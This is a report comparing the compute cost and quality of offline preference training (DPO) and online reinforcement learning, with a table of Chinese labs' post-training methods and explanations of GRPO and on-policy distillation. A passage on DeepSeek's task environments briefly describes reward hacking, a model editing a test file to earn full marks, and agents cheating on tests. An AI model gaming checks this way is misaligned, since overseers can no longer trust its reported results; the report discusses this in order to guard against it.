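This comparison assumes that the pairs already exist. If the developer has to generate both answers, that adds $4NT$ operations, which take as long as $16NT$. DPO then takes $32NT$ in chip time, and GRPO takes only eight times as much. Some developers generate a larger group of answers and keep only the best and the worst. With a group of 16, DPO loses nearly all of its advantage.

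| Method, for one prompt | Operations | Chip time | GRPO with 16 rollouts costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, existing pair | $16NT$ | $16NT$ | 16 times as much |
| DPO, two new answers | $20NT$ | $32NT$ | 8 times as much |
| DPO, best and worst of 16 new answers | $48NT$ | $144NT$ | 1.8 times as much |
| GRPO, 5 rollouts | $50NT$ | $80NT$ | 3.2 times as much |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | $160NT$ | $256NT$ | the same |

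The table assumes that all answers are equally long and that training uses each one once. It leaves out the computation needed to process prompts and judge answers, and the extra computation that long texts require. Judging takes almost no computation when a program checks a mathematical result, but a reward model as large as the policy would add $2N$ operations per token. The table also compares equal numbers of prompts, although the two methods may need different numbers to reach the same result.

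The number of rollouts matters a great deal, and it need not be 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 rollouts on school-level mathematics problems. The final accuracy was similar, and the smaller groups needed far fewer operations.

### Costs in practice

For models that reason at length, the example probably understates the chip time online RL needs. Generation takes half of GRPO's chip time in the table. In measurements collected in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it takes roughly 70%, 85% or, for very long answers, over 90% of each training step. These figures are for systems in which training waits until the answers it needs are finished. At 70%, the same 16 rollouts would take about $430NT$ of chip time, or 27 times as much as DPO on existing pairs.

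Ai2 had a similar experience with its open model Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it used 20 servers to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training servers still spent three quarters of their time waiting for answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that generation used about five times as much compute as training for this model and 14 times as much for a smaller one.

Smaller experiments show that offline training can take longer than online training when the time spent making the preference pairs is included. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), DPO on 10,000 existing examples took 2.0 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, while REINFORCE++, an online method, took 6.5. The paper's own offline method took 0.6 hours to train but 13.8 in total, because it first had to generate and score its data. The developer can reuse such data for later training runs on the same model,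 which lowers the average time per run.

DPO also takes little computing power in absolute terms. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), using it to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, took four hours and twenty minutes on four A100s, or about 17 chip-hours. A university group or a Chinese start-up can get that much computing time.

Online RL takes a lot of computing power when a developer uses it to teach reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the final RL runs for Olmo 3 took about 115,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the chip-hours for all final training runs. Including experiments and failed attempts, RL took 1.4 million of 8.3 million chip-hours, or 17%. That is about 11 chip-hours of experiments and failed attempts for each chip-hour of final RL. RL's share has grown far beyond the roughly 2% that OpenAI reported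 for InstructGPT.

A lack of chips would be a weak reason for choosing DPO for safety training with short answers. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, GRPO on 100,000 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 tokens per answer, would need about $6.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is roughly one six-thousandth of the $4 \times 10^{24}$ that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1. Even if experiments multiplied the computation by twelve, it would be about 0.2% of R1's total, so a company that can train such a model has enough computing power for online RL on refusals. With answers of 20,000 tokens, which are plausible for long reasoning or work with software tools, the same training and experiments would take about 4% of R1's total, and scarcity could begin to affect the choice.

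### What the saving costs in quality

Two comparisons from 2024 shaped the debate, although both used models that are now old. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified a weakness in DPO's mathematics. Suppose a model can give three answers and the data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO can minimize its loss by reducing the second answer's probability to zero, regardless of where the remaining probability goes. The model might then give 90% of the probability to the third answer, which no judge has seen. In PPO, the model writes new answers during training, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to those answers as well.

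The safety experiments used Llama 2 7B and a public collection of over 30,000 comparisons. After PPO, 99.5% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated answers brought it to 99.9%. A developer with few chips could thus get close to PPO's safety rate with carefully chosen pairs. But the DPO models were clearly less helpful than the PPO model, even after the repeated rounds.

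DPO failed completely on difficult programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B and let it submit ten programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of competition tasks. It solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. Repeated DPO reduced the score to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO reduced it to zero because the model produced meaningless scraps of code. The zero score suggests that the training run broke down, so it is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned version would have done.

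Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of fresh answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the same loss, a relative of DPO's, for online and offline training, so the methods differed only in where the answers came from. On four datasets, they compared models that had drifted equally far from their starting point. Online training generally performed better at every distance. Its lead at peak performance was large for summarising and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and general chat.

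Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap, but wider coverage of possible answers, better answers in the fixed data and larger models didn't account for it. Offline training improved models' ability to recognise the better of two answers but made them worse at writing good ones. It did work better when the fixed data resembled the model's own output. Because Tang and colleagues deliberately didn't match the compute of the two methods, their results don't show which is better for a developer with a fixed number of chips.

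Since these studies, GRPO has replaced PPO for online training in many reasoning systems, and for mathematics and code an automatic checker often takes the place of the reward model. Developers can also choose a method between offline and online training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested "semi-online" training at Meta, in which the model that writes the answers receives the latest parameters only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. Between these updates, many chips can generate answers in bulk without waiting for the training program.

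Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.4% of a set of 500 mathematics problems before this training and 53.7% after offline DPO. It solved 58.7% after fully online DPO, 58.1% after GRPO, and 58.9% after semi-online DPO with an update every 100 steps, so occasional updates were enough to gain the whole benefit of online training. This helps developers with few chips, but the model still has to generate fresh answers, which accounts for much of the computation.

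The gap was even larger on open-ended chat. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpful answers, rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with offline DPO and to 62.8% with online DPO. Part of the online gain may come from learning to score well with the reward model, since answers grew longer during training, although the test corrects for length. Generating answers also took a much smaller share of the computing than it did for Olmo 3. In most of the experiments, Meta used 32 chips for training and only 8 for generation.

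The broadest comparison from 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), found smaller and less consistent differences. It covered about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, all using the same code and grade-school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO with four rollouts solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. This form of GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used two chips instead of one. At 0.5 billion parameters, online RL used 46 times as much computing power as DPO and did slightly worse.

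When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on harder mathematics problems from another collection, the gap almost vanished, with online RL scoring 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. The models had trained only on the easier problems, so this tests how well the gains transfer, not how well each method teaches hard mathematics. Li lacked the chips to run online RL on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show how the two methods compare in models with hundreds of billions.

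### Why refusals are easier than long tasks

Offline training works best when the model can already produce the right behaviour and only needs to do it more often. A model that has read much of the internet can already write a polite refusal, and a pair that contrasts a refusal with a recipe for poison trains it to choose the refusal. The decisive difference between the two answers often comes in the first sentence. Tone and format can be trained in a similar way. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised the score in Li's experiments from 75.8% to 83.9%, and Li attributes much of the difference between methods at that size to whether answers follow the required format. Meta's chat results show that offline training can improve a model's manner, but online training may still improve its answers much more.

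In long reasoning, an early choice affects everything that follows. A model trained on another model's solutions learns how to continue from that model's steps. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem for supervised training, where a model may learn to continue such text well and still perform poorly because it can't write equally good beginnings itself. The same applies to preference pairs that another model wrote. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations its training data cover, it has a 90% chance of staying within them for 10 steps but only a 37% chance for 100. In online training, the model reaches situations outside those data during training and learns from the results.

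Agent tasks, in which a model acts through software, add another difficulty. A stored transcript shows what happened after one command, but not what would have happened after a different one. As Besta and colleagues point out, DPO can't directly explore behaviour outside its dataset. An online system can run the other command and score the outcome, but this makes rollouts longer. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that agent tasks and conversations with many turns will increase the share of time spent on generation, and reports that one round of generation already takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

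This affects safety as well as ability. A model can refuse a dangerous request in one sentence, but an agent that must not delete a user's files or cheat on a test has to behave well over hundreds of steps, including after its own mistakes. Online RL needs the most computing power for such tasks, and fixed preference pairs are also the worst substitute for it there.

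## What Chinese technical reports say about training methods

Chinese companies used DPO mainly in 2024, when many Western companies did too, and from 2025 the leading Chinese companies made online RL the main part of their post-training. DPO therefore became less common in China as the United States tightened its chip controls, although it should have become more common if a shortage of chips was pushing Chinese developers towards offline preference training.

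Most of the evidence comes from technical reports, in which companies describe how they designed, trained and tested an open-weight model. The table lists the methods each company says it used after supervised fine-tuning. It marks a model as mixed if the developer used both offline and online training. On-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives each word, counts as online. The dates are those of the reports, and some models came out a few months earlier.

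| Date | Model | Developer | Methods after SFT | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Qwen | Alibaba | PPO | Online |
| Sep 2023 | Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | PPO | Online |
| Jan 2024 | DeepSeek LLM 67B | DeepSeek | DPO | Offline |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | GRPO | Online |
| Jul 2024 | Qwen2 | Alibaba | DPO on fixed pairs, then on new answers | Mixed |
| Nov 2024 | Hunyuan-Large | Tencent | DPO on fixed pairs and new answers together | Mixed |
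| Dec 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | DPO, then GRPO | Mixed |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | GRPO | Online |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | GRPO in several stages | Online |
| Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | RL scored mainly on final answers | Online |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | GRPO for reasoning, then general RL | Online |
| May 2025 | Hunyuan-TurboS | Tencent | RL on science and mathematics, then on general instructions | Online |
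| Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | CISPO, MiniMax's own RL method | Online |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | RL with automatic checks and self-criticism | Online |
| Aug 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | RL for specialist models, then for a combined one | Online |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | GRPO | Online |
| Dec 2025 | MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | RL on software tasks | Online |
| Feb 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | RL on text and images together | Online |
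| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | RL with generation and training running separately | Online |
| Early to mid-2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | GRPO, then on-policy distillation | Online |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | RL, then on-policy distillation | Online |
| Sep 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | RL, then on-policy distillation | Online |
| Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | More RL on Kimi K3 | Online |

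### The rise and fall of DPO

The first US chip controls came seven months before Rafailov and colleagues published DPO. In September 2023, Alibaba and Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, described using PPO, the most demanding of the standard methods. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the four copies of a model that PPO needs fitted on a modest number of chips.

DeepSeek's first large model, with 67 billion parameters, is the only purely offline case in the table. DPO was new, easy to run and needed far less software than online RL, and these are more likely reasons for the choice than a shortage of chips. Online RL on 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers of 1,000 tokens to each, would have taken about 4,600 chip-hours, based on the earlier estimate for GRPO and Nvidia A100 chips working at a third of their top speed. DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s could have finished that in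 about half an hour.

Four months later, DeepSeek switched methods and trained V2 with GRPO, first on mathematics and code and then on human preferences. It reported that online training had clearly outperformed offline training in its preference experiments, but that the result might differ in other settings. The US government had banned sales of the H800, the chip DeepSeek was using, in October 2023, so chips were already harder to buy when the company moved to the more demanding method.

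DPO was equally popular outside China. The French company Mistral used it for Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in July 2024. Meta was not short of chips, having trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. A Chinese company that chose DPO in 2024 was following common practice.

Some of the training that Chinese companies called DPO also took more computing power than the name suggests. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO at Alibaba. For the first, Alibaba assembled a fixed set of preference pairs. Annotators ranked answers from Qwen models of different sizes, and for mathematics Alibaba paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. It also gave models written principles on safety and values and had them produce answers that either followed or broke these principles.

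In the second round, the model being trained wrote several new answers to each prompt. A reward model picked the best and the worst, the model was trained on that pair with DPO, and the cycle repeated. This method uses DPO's formula but involves much of the work of online RL. Alibaba doesn't say how many answers it generated per prompt, but if it was 16, GRPO would have taken only about 1.8 times as much chip time, by the earlier estimate. Tencent described a similar combination for Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, but trained on the fixed pairs and the new answers in a single stage.

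Qwen2.5 was the turning point because Alibaba trained it with both DPO and GRPO. The company fine-tuned the model on over a million examples, then used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs, and then GRPO. DPO covered skills such as reasoning and following instructions, where a reward model scored answers unreliably but Alibaba could check them in other ways. GRPO covered qualities that the reward model could score, including truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

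Alibaba used online RL to train manners and safety, and preference pairs to train reasoning. A company trying to save chips on alignment would be expected to do the reverse, because preference pairs need less computing power. Alibaba is only one company, and the answers it trained with online RL were short, which made the training less demanding. But the case shows that a large Chinese developer had enough computing power to use online RL for alignment in 2024 and considered it worthwhile.

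### Online RL from 2025

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review of language models, identifies the emphasis on reinforcement learning (RL) as R1's defining feature. After R1, other developers had a published method for improving reasoning with online RL, and all 15 models from 2025 and 2026 in the table relied mainly on it.

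*A Full View of Industrial Post-Training Practice* (walkinglabs, 2026), a survey of what companies had made public by May 2026, gives details of several of these models. For Kimi k1.5, released in the same month as R1, Moonshot generated many answers to each problem and rewarded those that reached the right result. The model's answers became long-winded, so Moonshot gave extra reward to the shorter correct ones. Preference training was still useful for smaller jobs like this one, where the developer already had a long and a short solution and wanted the model to favor the short one.

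Alibaba trained QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with two rounds of RL. In the first, a program checked mathematical answers and ran the model's code. In the second, a reward model and some fixed rules scored the model's answers on general tasks, and a small number of training steps improved how well it followed instructions and matched human preferences. For Qwen3, Alibaba taught reasoning with GRPO on only 3,995 problems, each with a checkable answer. It then trained the model to answer with or without long reasoning, and finished with a round of RL for general abilities and safety.

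MiniMax and Moonshot extended online RL to tasks with no single right answer. MiniMax trained M1 with automatic checks on mathematics, logic puzzles and software repairs, but used a model as the judge for creative writing and open questions. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes RL in real and artificial environments, where Moonshot combined automatic checks with the model's scoring of its own answers against a list of criteria.

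In these cases, companies with few chips used online RL for more than mathematics and code, which counts against the scarcity view. The evidence is weaker on safety than on tone and helpfulness, because the companies rarely say how much of a general RL stage went to each. A round that covers "general abilities and safety" might contain thousands of dangerous requests or a few dozen.

During 2025 developers also moved from questions with short answers to agent tasks, for which fixed preference pairs are least suitable. MiniMax built training tasks for M2.1 from changes programmers had made to public software. It restored each project to its state before the change and asked the model to fix the bug. It could reuse the same change by asking the model to write a test that exposed the bug or to review the programmer's repair. According to walkinglabs, this gave MiniMax more than 10,000 runnable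 code changes and over 140,000 tasks.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot combined text and images in a single round of RL, after fine-tuning that contained no images. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot have also trained separate specialist models with RL and merged them into one model. DeepSeek did this for V3.2 in late 2025 and describes a later version of the method in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on Moonshot's report, the company trained nine specialists for Kimi K3, covering three levels of reasoning effort in each of three areas, and merged them by on-policy distillation.

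The US government tightened its controls during this same period, first on high-bandwidth memory and then on the H20. The increase in online RL more likely happened because developers everywhere saw how well R1 and o1 worked than because of these controls. The South Korean model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) went through almost the same stages as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, with large-scale RL followed by on-policy distillation from twelve specialist models, even though its developers were not subject to the restrictions on Chinese companies. Chinese companies could also still rent Nvidia chips abroad, so tighter controls on sales did not necessarily leave them with less compute.

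### DeepSeek's unchanged method

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), DeepSeek reports that it post-trained the model with SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, much as it had trained V4. It chose to "refrain from introducing novel post-training algorithms" and worked on the training tasks instead. With the method held fixed, DeepSeek found that better data and environments (software settings in which the model can act and its actions can be checked) accounted for "essentially all of the observed gains".

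DeepSeek has largely automated building these environments. For a programming task, an AI agent first checks whether a public software project can run in an isolated container and whether a program can test the results. If so, the agent chooses a starting point in the project's history, designs a task and specifies what a correct solution must do. Another agent installs the software, writes up the task and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts for mistakes in the task and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the process again.

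The search for ways to cheat matters for alignment. If the checker only looks at whether a test file records success, a model could earn full marks by editing the file, and online RL would make it more likely to do so again. DeepSeek doesn't say how many loopholes its inspectors miss, but it lists containing "misbehavior by increasingly capable agents" among the main difficulties of running so many agents at once.

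DeepSeek credits data and environments for its model's improvement, but it kept its algorithm the same, so its results can't show how much a better algorithm would have helped. It also increased the compute for RL, and the model's scores on programming tests kept rising as training went on, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra compute. The effects of data and compute are hard to separate, since new tasks only help if the model has the compute to attempt them, and making a task also uses compute because several agents have to generate long attempts.

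Training V4.1-Flash took millions of simultaneous sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run programs without affecting anything else. DeepSeek runs them on machines separate from its training GPUs, and it raised the number on each machine from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. At 2,500 per machine, a million sandboxes need about 400 machines. Much of the extra hardware for agent training is therefore ordinary servers, although the model that acts in the sandboxes still needs AI chips.

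If developers with very different resources all use roughly the same method, a shortage of chips will affect how much training they do with it. A company with fewer chips can give the model fewer tasks, let it make fewer attempts at each one or stop training sooner. A table of methods would still list the training as "RL", and the company's description of it might not change even if an alignment team lost nine tenths of its rollouts.

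### Post-training's share of compute

DeepSeek has published enough figures to show how much more computing time it now uses for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, of which post-training took about 5,000, or 0.2%. The true share was probably higher, because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on output from its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours don't appear to include the time spent training those models.

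*LLMs4All* estimates that DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million. Turning it into R1 cost less than $300,000, or roughly 5% of that amount. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. If pre-training took about as many chip-hours as it had for V3, 10% would be around 266,000 chip-hours, over fifty times as many as V3's post-training used a year earlier.

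MiniMax spent a similar amount on M1. It reported that the RL took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of roughly $535,000. The final RL runs for Ai2's Olmo 3, a smaller American model, took less than half as many chip-hours, so the Chinese figures are not evidence that developers there skimped on RL. The Chinese figures all exclude failed attempts and experiments, which took most of the chip time Ai2 spent on RL.

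For some Chinese companies, a shortage of compute seems to have limited pre-training more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations) than the leading closed models had. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training. It also found that V3.2 often needed longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Longer answers are a disadvantage in online RL, where generating every token of every rollout takes compute.

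In its report on Kimi K3, Moonshot similarly argued that developers of open models had made rapid progress with RL and long reasoning over the previous two years but had barely increased the size of their models (*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*). K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was an attempt to catch up on size. Moonshot did not cut back on RL to train the larger model. It created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and testing, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (Kimi Team, 2026) presents RL on general, agent and coding tasks as the main feature of post-training. When the model came out in July, the company was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers.

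Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an improved K3 with the same number of parameters and no new pre-training. On its Kimi blog, the company attributes the improvement to "substantially larger post-training compute" and joint RL across hundreds of kinds of task. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on an independent index of model ability, compared with about 44 for K3, in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* ("Kimi's biggest myth is that it wants everything, but its chips are limited", 2026).

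More RL on an existing model can be a sensible way to use scarce chips, because it avoids another pre-training run. A chip shortage would then lead to more online RL, the opposite of what the scarcity view predicts. Moonshot hasn't said this was its reason, and it had commercial grounds for improving K3 quickly before a planned share sale. Its blog post also gives no figure for the extra compute. The skills Moonshot highlights, including coding, 3D modelling and financial research, are things customers pay for. They show that the company had enough compute for a great deal of online RL, but not that it would use much to make a model safer.

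### What companies leave out

Companies choose what to include in their technical reports, and they have commercial reasons to describe clever methods at length and routine or embarrassing ones briefly. The table counts both Qwen3's 3,995 reasoning problems and Kimi K3's tens of millions of sandboxes as online RL. Few companies report the number of rollouts, and the published accounts of these models don't give separate figures for post-training compute spent on ability and on safety.

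The strongest developers also publish the most. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have fewer chips than OpenAI but far more than most of the world's developers. A company with a few hundred chips is more likely to fine-tune another developer's open model, perhaps with DPO, and publish nothing about it. If a shortage of chips leads any developers to choose offline training, it is probably companies like this, which are missing from the table.

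Outsiders know little about how Alibaba trained closed models such as Qwen4-Max. Even the makers of open-weight models do not always explain their training methods. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot announced the model with a launch post instead of a technical report, and that most of the post lists test results. The most recent entry in the table therefore relies on a company's description of its own product, which lacks the detail needed to check it.

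The record also can't show what these companies would have done with more chips. Moonshot ran enough online RL to make K3 competitive, but with twice the compute it might have run twice as much, or used some of the compute for alignment experiments that it never started. Projects that a company decided not to begin don't appear in its technical reports. The dates in the table are good evidence that Chinese companies did not generally retreat to DPO, but much weaker evidence about how much alignment work they gave up.

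## How online reinforcement learning was made cheaper

Chinese companies could make online RL the main part of their post-training partly because engineers kept reducing its cost. In 2023 Alibaba and Baichuan used PPO, which keeps four models in memory at once and usually needs many human comparisons. By 2026 DeepSeek used neither a value model nor a separate reward model, and it stored most of its model's parameters in four bits each while generating rollouts. The adaptation view depends on savings like these, because a developer with few chips has little reason to settle for DPO if online RL becomes cheap enough.

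### Replacing the value model with a group average

PPO compares each answer's score with the score that the value model expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, introduced GRPO, which works out the expected score from the answers themselves. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

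$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. As in PPO, a positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. If two are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the computing time used to generate them is wasted. Developers therefore look for problems that the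 model solves some of the time. For Qwen3, Alibaba chose reasoning problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

GRPO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't train a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. In a common set-up, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. With four models of 7 billion parameters each, PPO would need about 250 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. GRPO would need 140 gigabytes, or 44% less. The saving in chip time is smaller. By the earlier estimate, GRPO uses as much chip time per token as $16N$ operations of training, half of it for generation. Training a value model would add at least $6N$, so leaving it out saves a little over a quarter.

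Saving resources was one of DeepSeek's stated reasons for dropping the value model, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as a "substantial memory and computational burden". The paper's other reason, unrelated to computing power, is that a reward model usually scores only the finished answer, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that long reasoning makes this harder still, because the language model may later revise what it wrote at the start.

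DeepSeek also compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using a model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did much worse than GRPO at the usual value of $\lambda$, a setting that controls how far training relies on the value model's estimates partway through an answer. PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once $\lambda$ had been carefully tuned to 1. At that value, PPO relies on an answer's final score and uses the value model only to estimate the expected score, which GRPO estimates with the group average. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical, "especially when training large-scale models with constrained resources".

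Computing power hardly constrained the first model DeepSeek trained this way. The training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. One pass through the questions would have taken no more than 2,800 hours on one A100, or 17 minutes on DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s. PPO would have taken 23 minutes. The saving becomes important with larger models, longer answers and many experiments.

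Developers later tried to learn more from each rollout. Because generating rollouts is slow, they often use one batch for several updates, and MiniMax used each batch for 16. GRPO prevents sudden changes to the model by ignoring tokens whose probability has already shifted a lot. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that these were often rare words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which mark where a model re-examines its own reasoning, and that they no longer affected training after the first update. MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps every token but limits how much each one can affect an update. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it matched the competition mathematics score of DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, in half as many training steps.

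### How DeepSeek-V4 merges its specialists

DeepSeek combined several ways of saving computing power in V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It first trained separate specialist models for areas including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. It trained each specialist with SFT on examples from its area, then with GRPO using rewards designed for that area. DeepSeek also trained specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.

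For V3.2, DeepSeek had used a further stage of RL on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how on-policy distillation replaced this stage entirely. A single student model writes an answer, and a specialist reads the same text and calculates how probable it would have made each possible next token. Training changes the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

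Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ specialists (there were more than ten), and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. The student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist. This form of the KL divergence is called reverse KL because it averages over the student's outputs rather than the teacher's. It heavily penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

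Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher 90% and 10%. The divergence is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31,$$

and training reduces it by making the first token more probable. In GRPO, an answer of 10,000 tokens produces a single score. In on-policy distillation, the same answer produces 10,000 comparisons with the teacher, so the student can learn much more from each rollout.

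The chips still have to generate the rollouts. In experiments for *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a step of ordinary on-policy distillation took 868 seconds on two Nvidia B200 chips, most of it spent on generation. Using three frozen models instead of one to process the student's text made the step only 20% longer. Extra teachers therefore add relatively little time, as long as the developer has room to store them.

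Saving compute was probably not DeepSeek's only aim, because it passed up one further saving. Many developers compare the student and the teacher only on the token that the student wrote. In the example, this gives −0.41 if the student wrote the first token and 1.39 if it wrote the second. The average is still 0.31, but the individual values vary widely, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. It therefore compared the probabilities of all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing these for a text of a million tokens would take at least 200 gigabytes per teacher, at two bytes for each probability. DeepSeek instead stored the signals from each teacher's last layer and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them.

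DeepSeek also found a way to run RL on idle chips. Its cluster can interrupt any job when a more urgent one arrives. The system records each token of an answer as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can later continue from where it stopped. Restarting these answers from the beginning would waste chip time. It would also train the model to write too briefly, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. If safety training has a low priority, a system like this would let it use idle chips without losing its progress.

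### Automatic judges and four-bit rollouts

A program can check a sum but can't easily judge whether a reply is tactful. To score qualities like tact, developers have relied on reward models trained on human comparisons, with mixed results. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness while developing R1, the reward scores rose but the model got worse at competitive programming.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced this kind of reward model with a generative reward model, which reasons about an answer in words before scoring it against a list of criteria. The model being trained also serves as the reward model. DeepSeek used RL to improve its scoring along with its other skills, and reports needing only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations".

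This saves human work more clearly than it saves chip time, because a generative reward model, unlike an ordinary one, has to write out its reasoning, and generating text is slow. Its main advantage for alignment is that a developer can change what it rewards by editing the criteria instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. However, a model that judges its own answers may make the same mistakes in judging as it made in answering. DeepSeek calls the scores "highly robust", but a company training a model to be honest would still want people to check many of them.

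DeepSeek sped up generation by storing the parameters of V4's experts, the parts of the model that are active only for some tokens, in 4 bits instead of 8. This halves the number of bits the chip has to fetch from memory for those parameters, and fetching is what slows generation down. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic on present chips. DeepSeek applied the same rounding during training so that the model could adapt to it. V4 also needs less computation and memory for long texts. After a million tokens, the larger version needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to generate the next token, and 10% as much memory to store the text so far. Long agent tasks, on which offline training does worst, benefit most from these savings.

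### What the published costs leave out

Developers have published the cost of several RL runs, but most figures cover only the final, successful run. The table draws on the R1, MiniMax-M1 and Qwen3 reports and on *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model trained mainly for Indian languages.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: RL and preparation of SFT data | 147,000 (H800) | Pre-training; tests on a smaller model |
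| MiniMax-M1: RL | about 258,000 (H800) | Further pre-training and SFT |
| Qwen3-8B: RL | 17,920 | The model's earlier training |
| Qwen3-8B: on-policy distillation | 1,800 | The model's earlier training; the teacher's training |
| Indian reasoning model: RL | 763 (H200) | Tests, discarded runs, retries and experiments |

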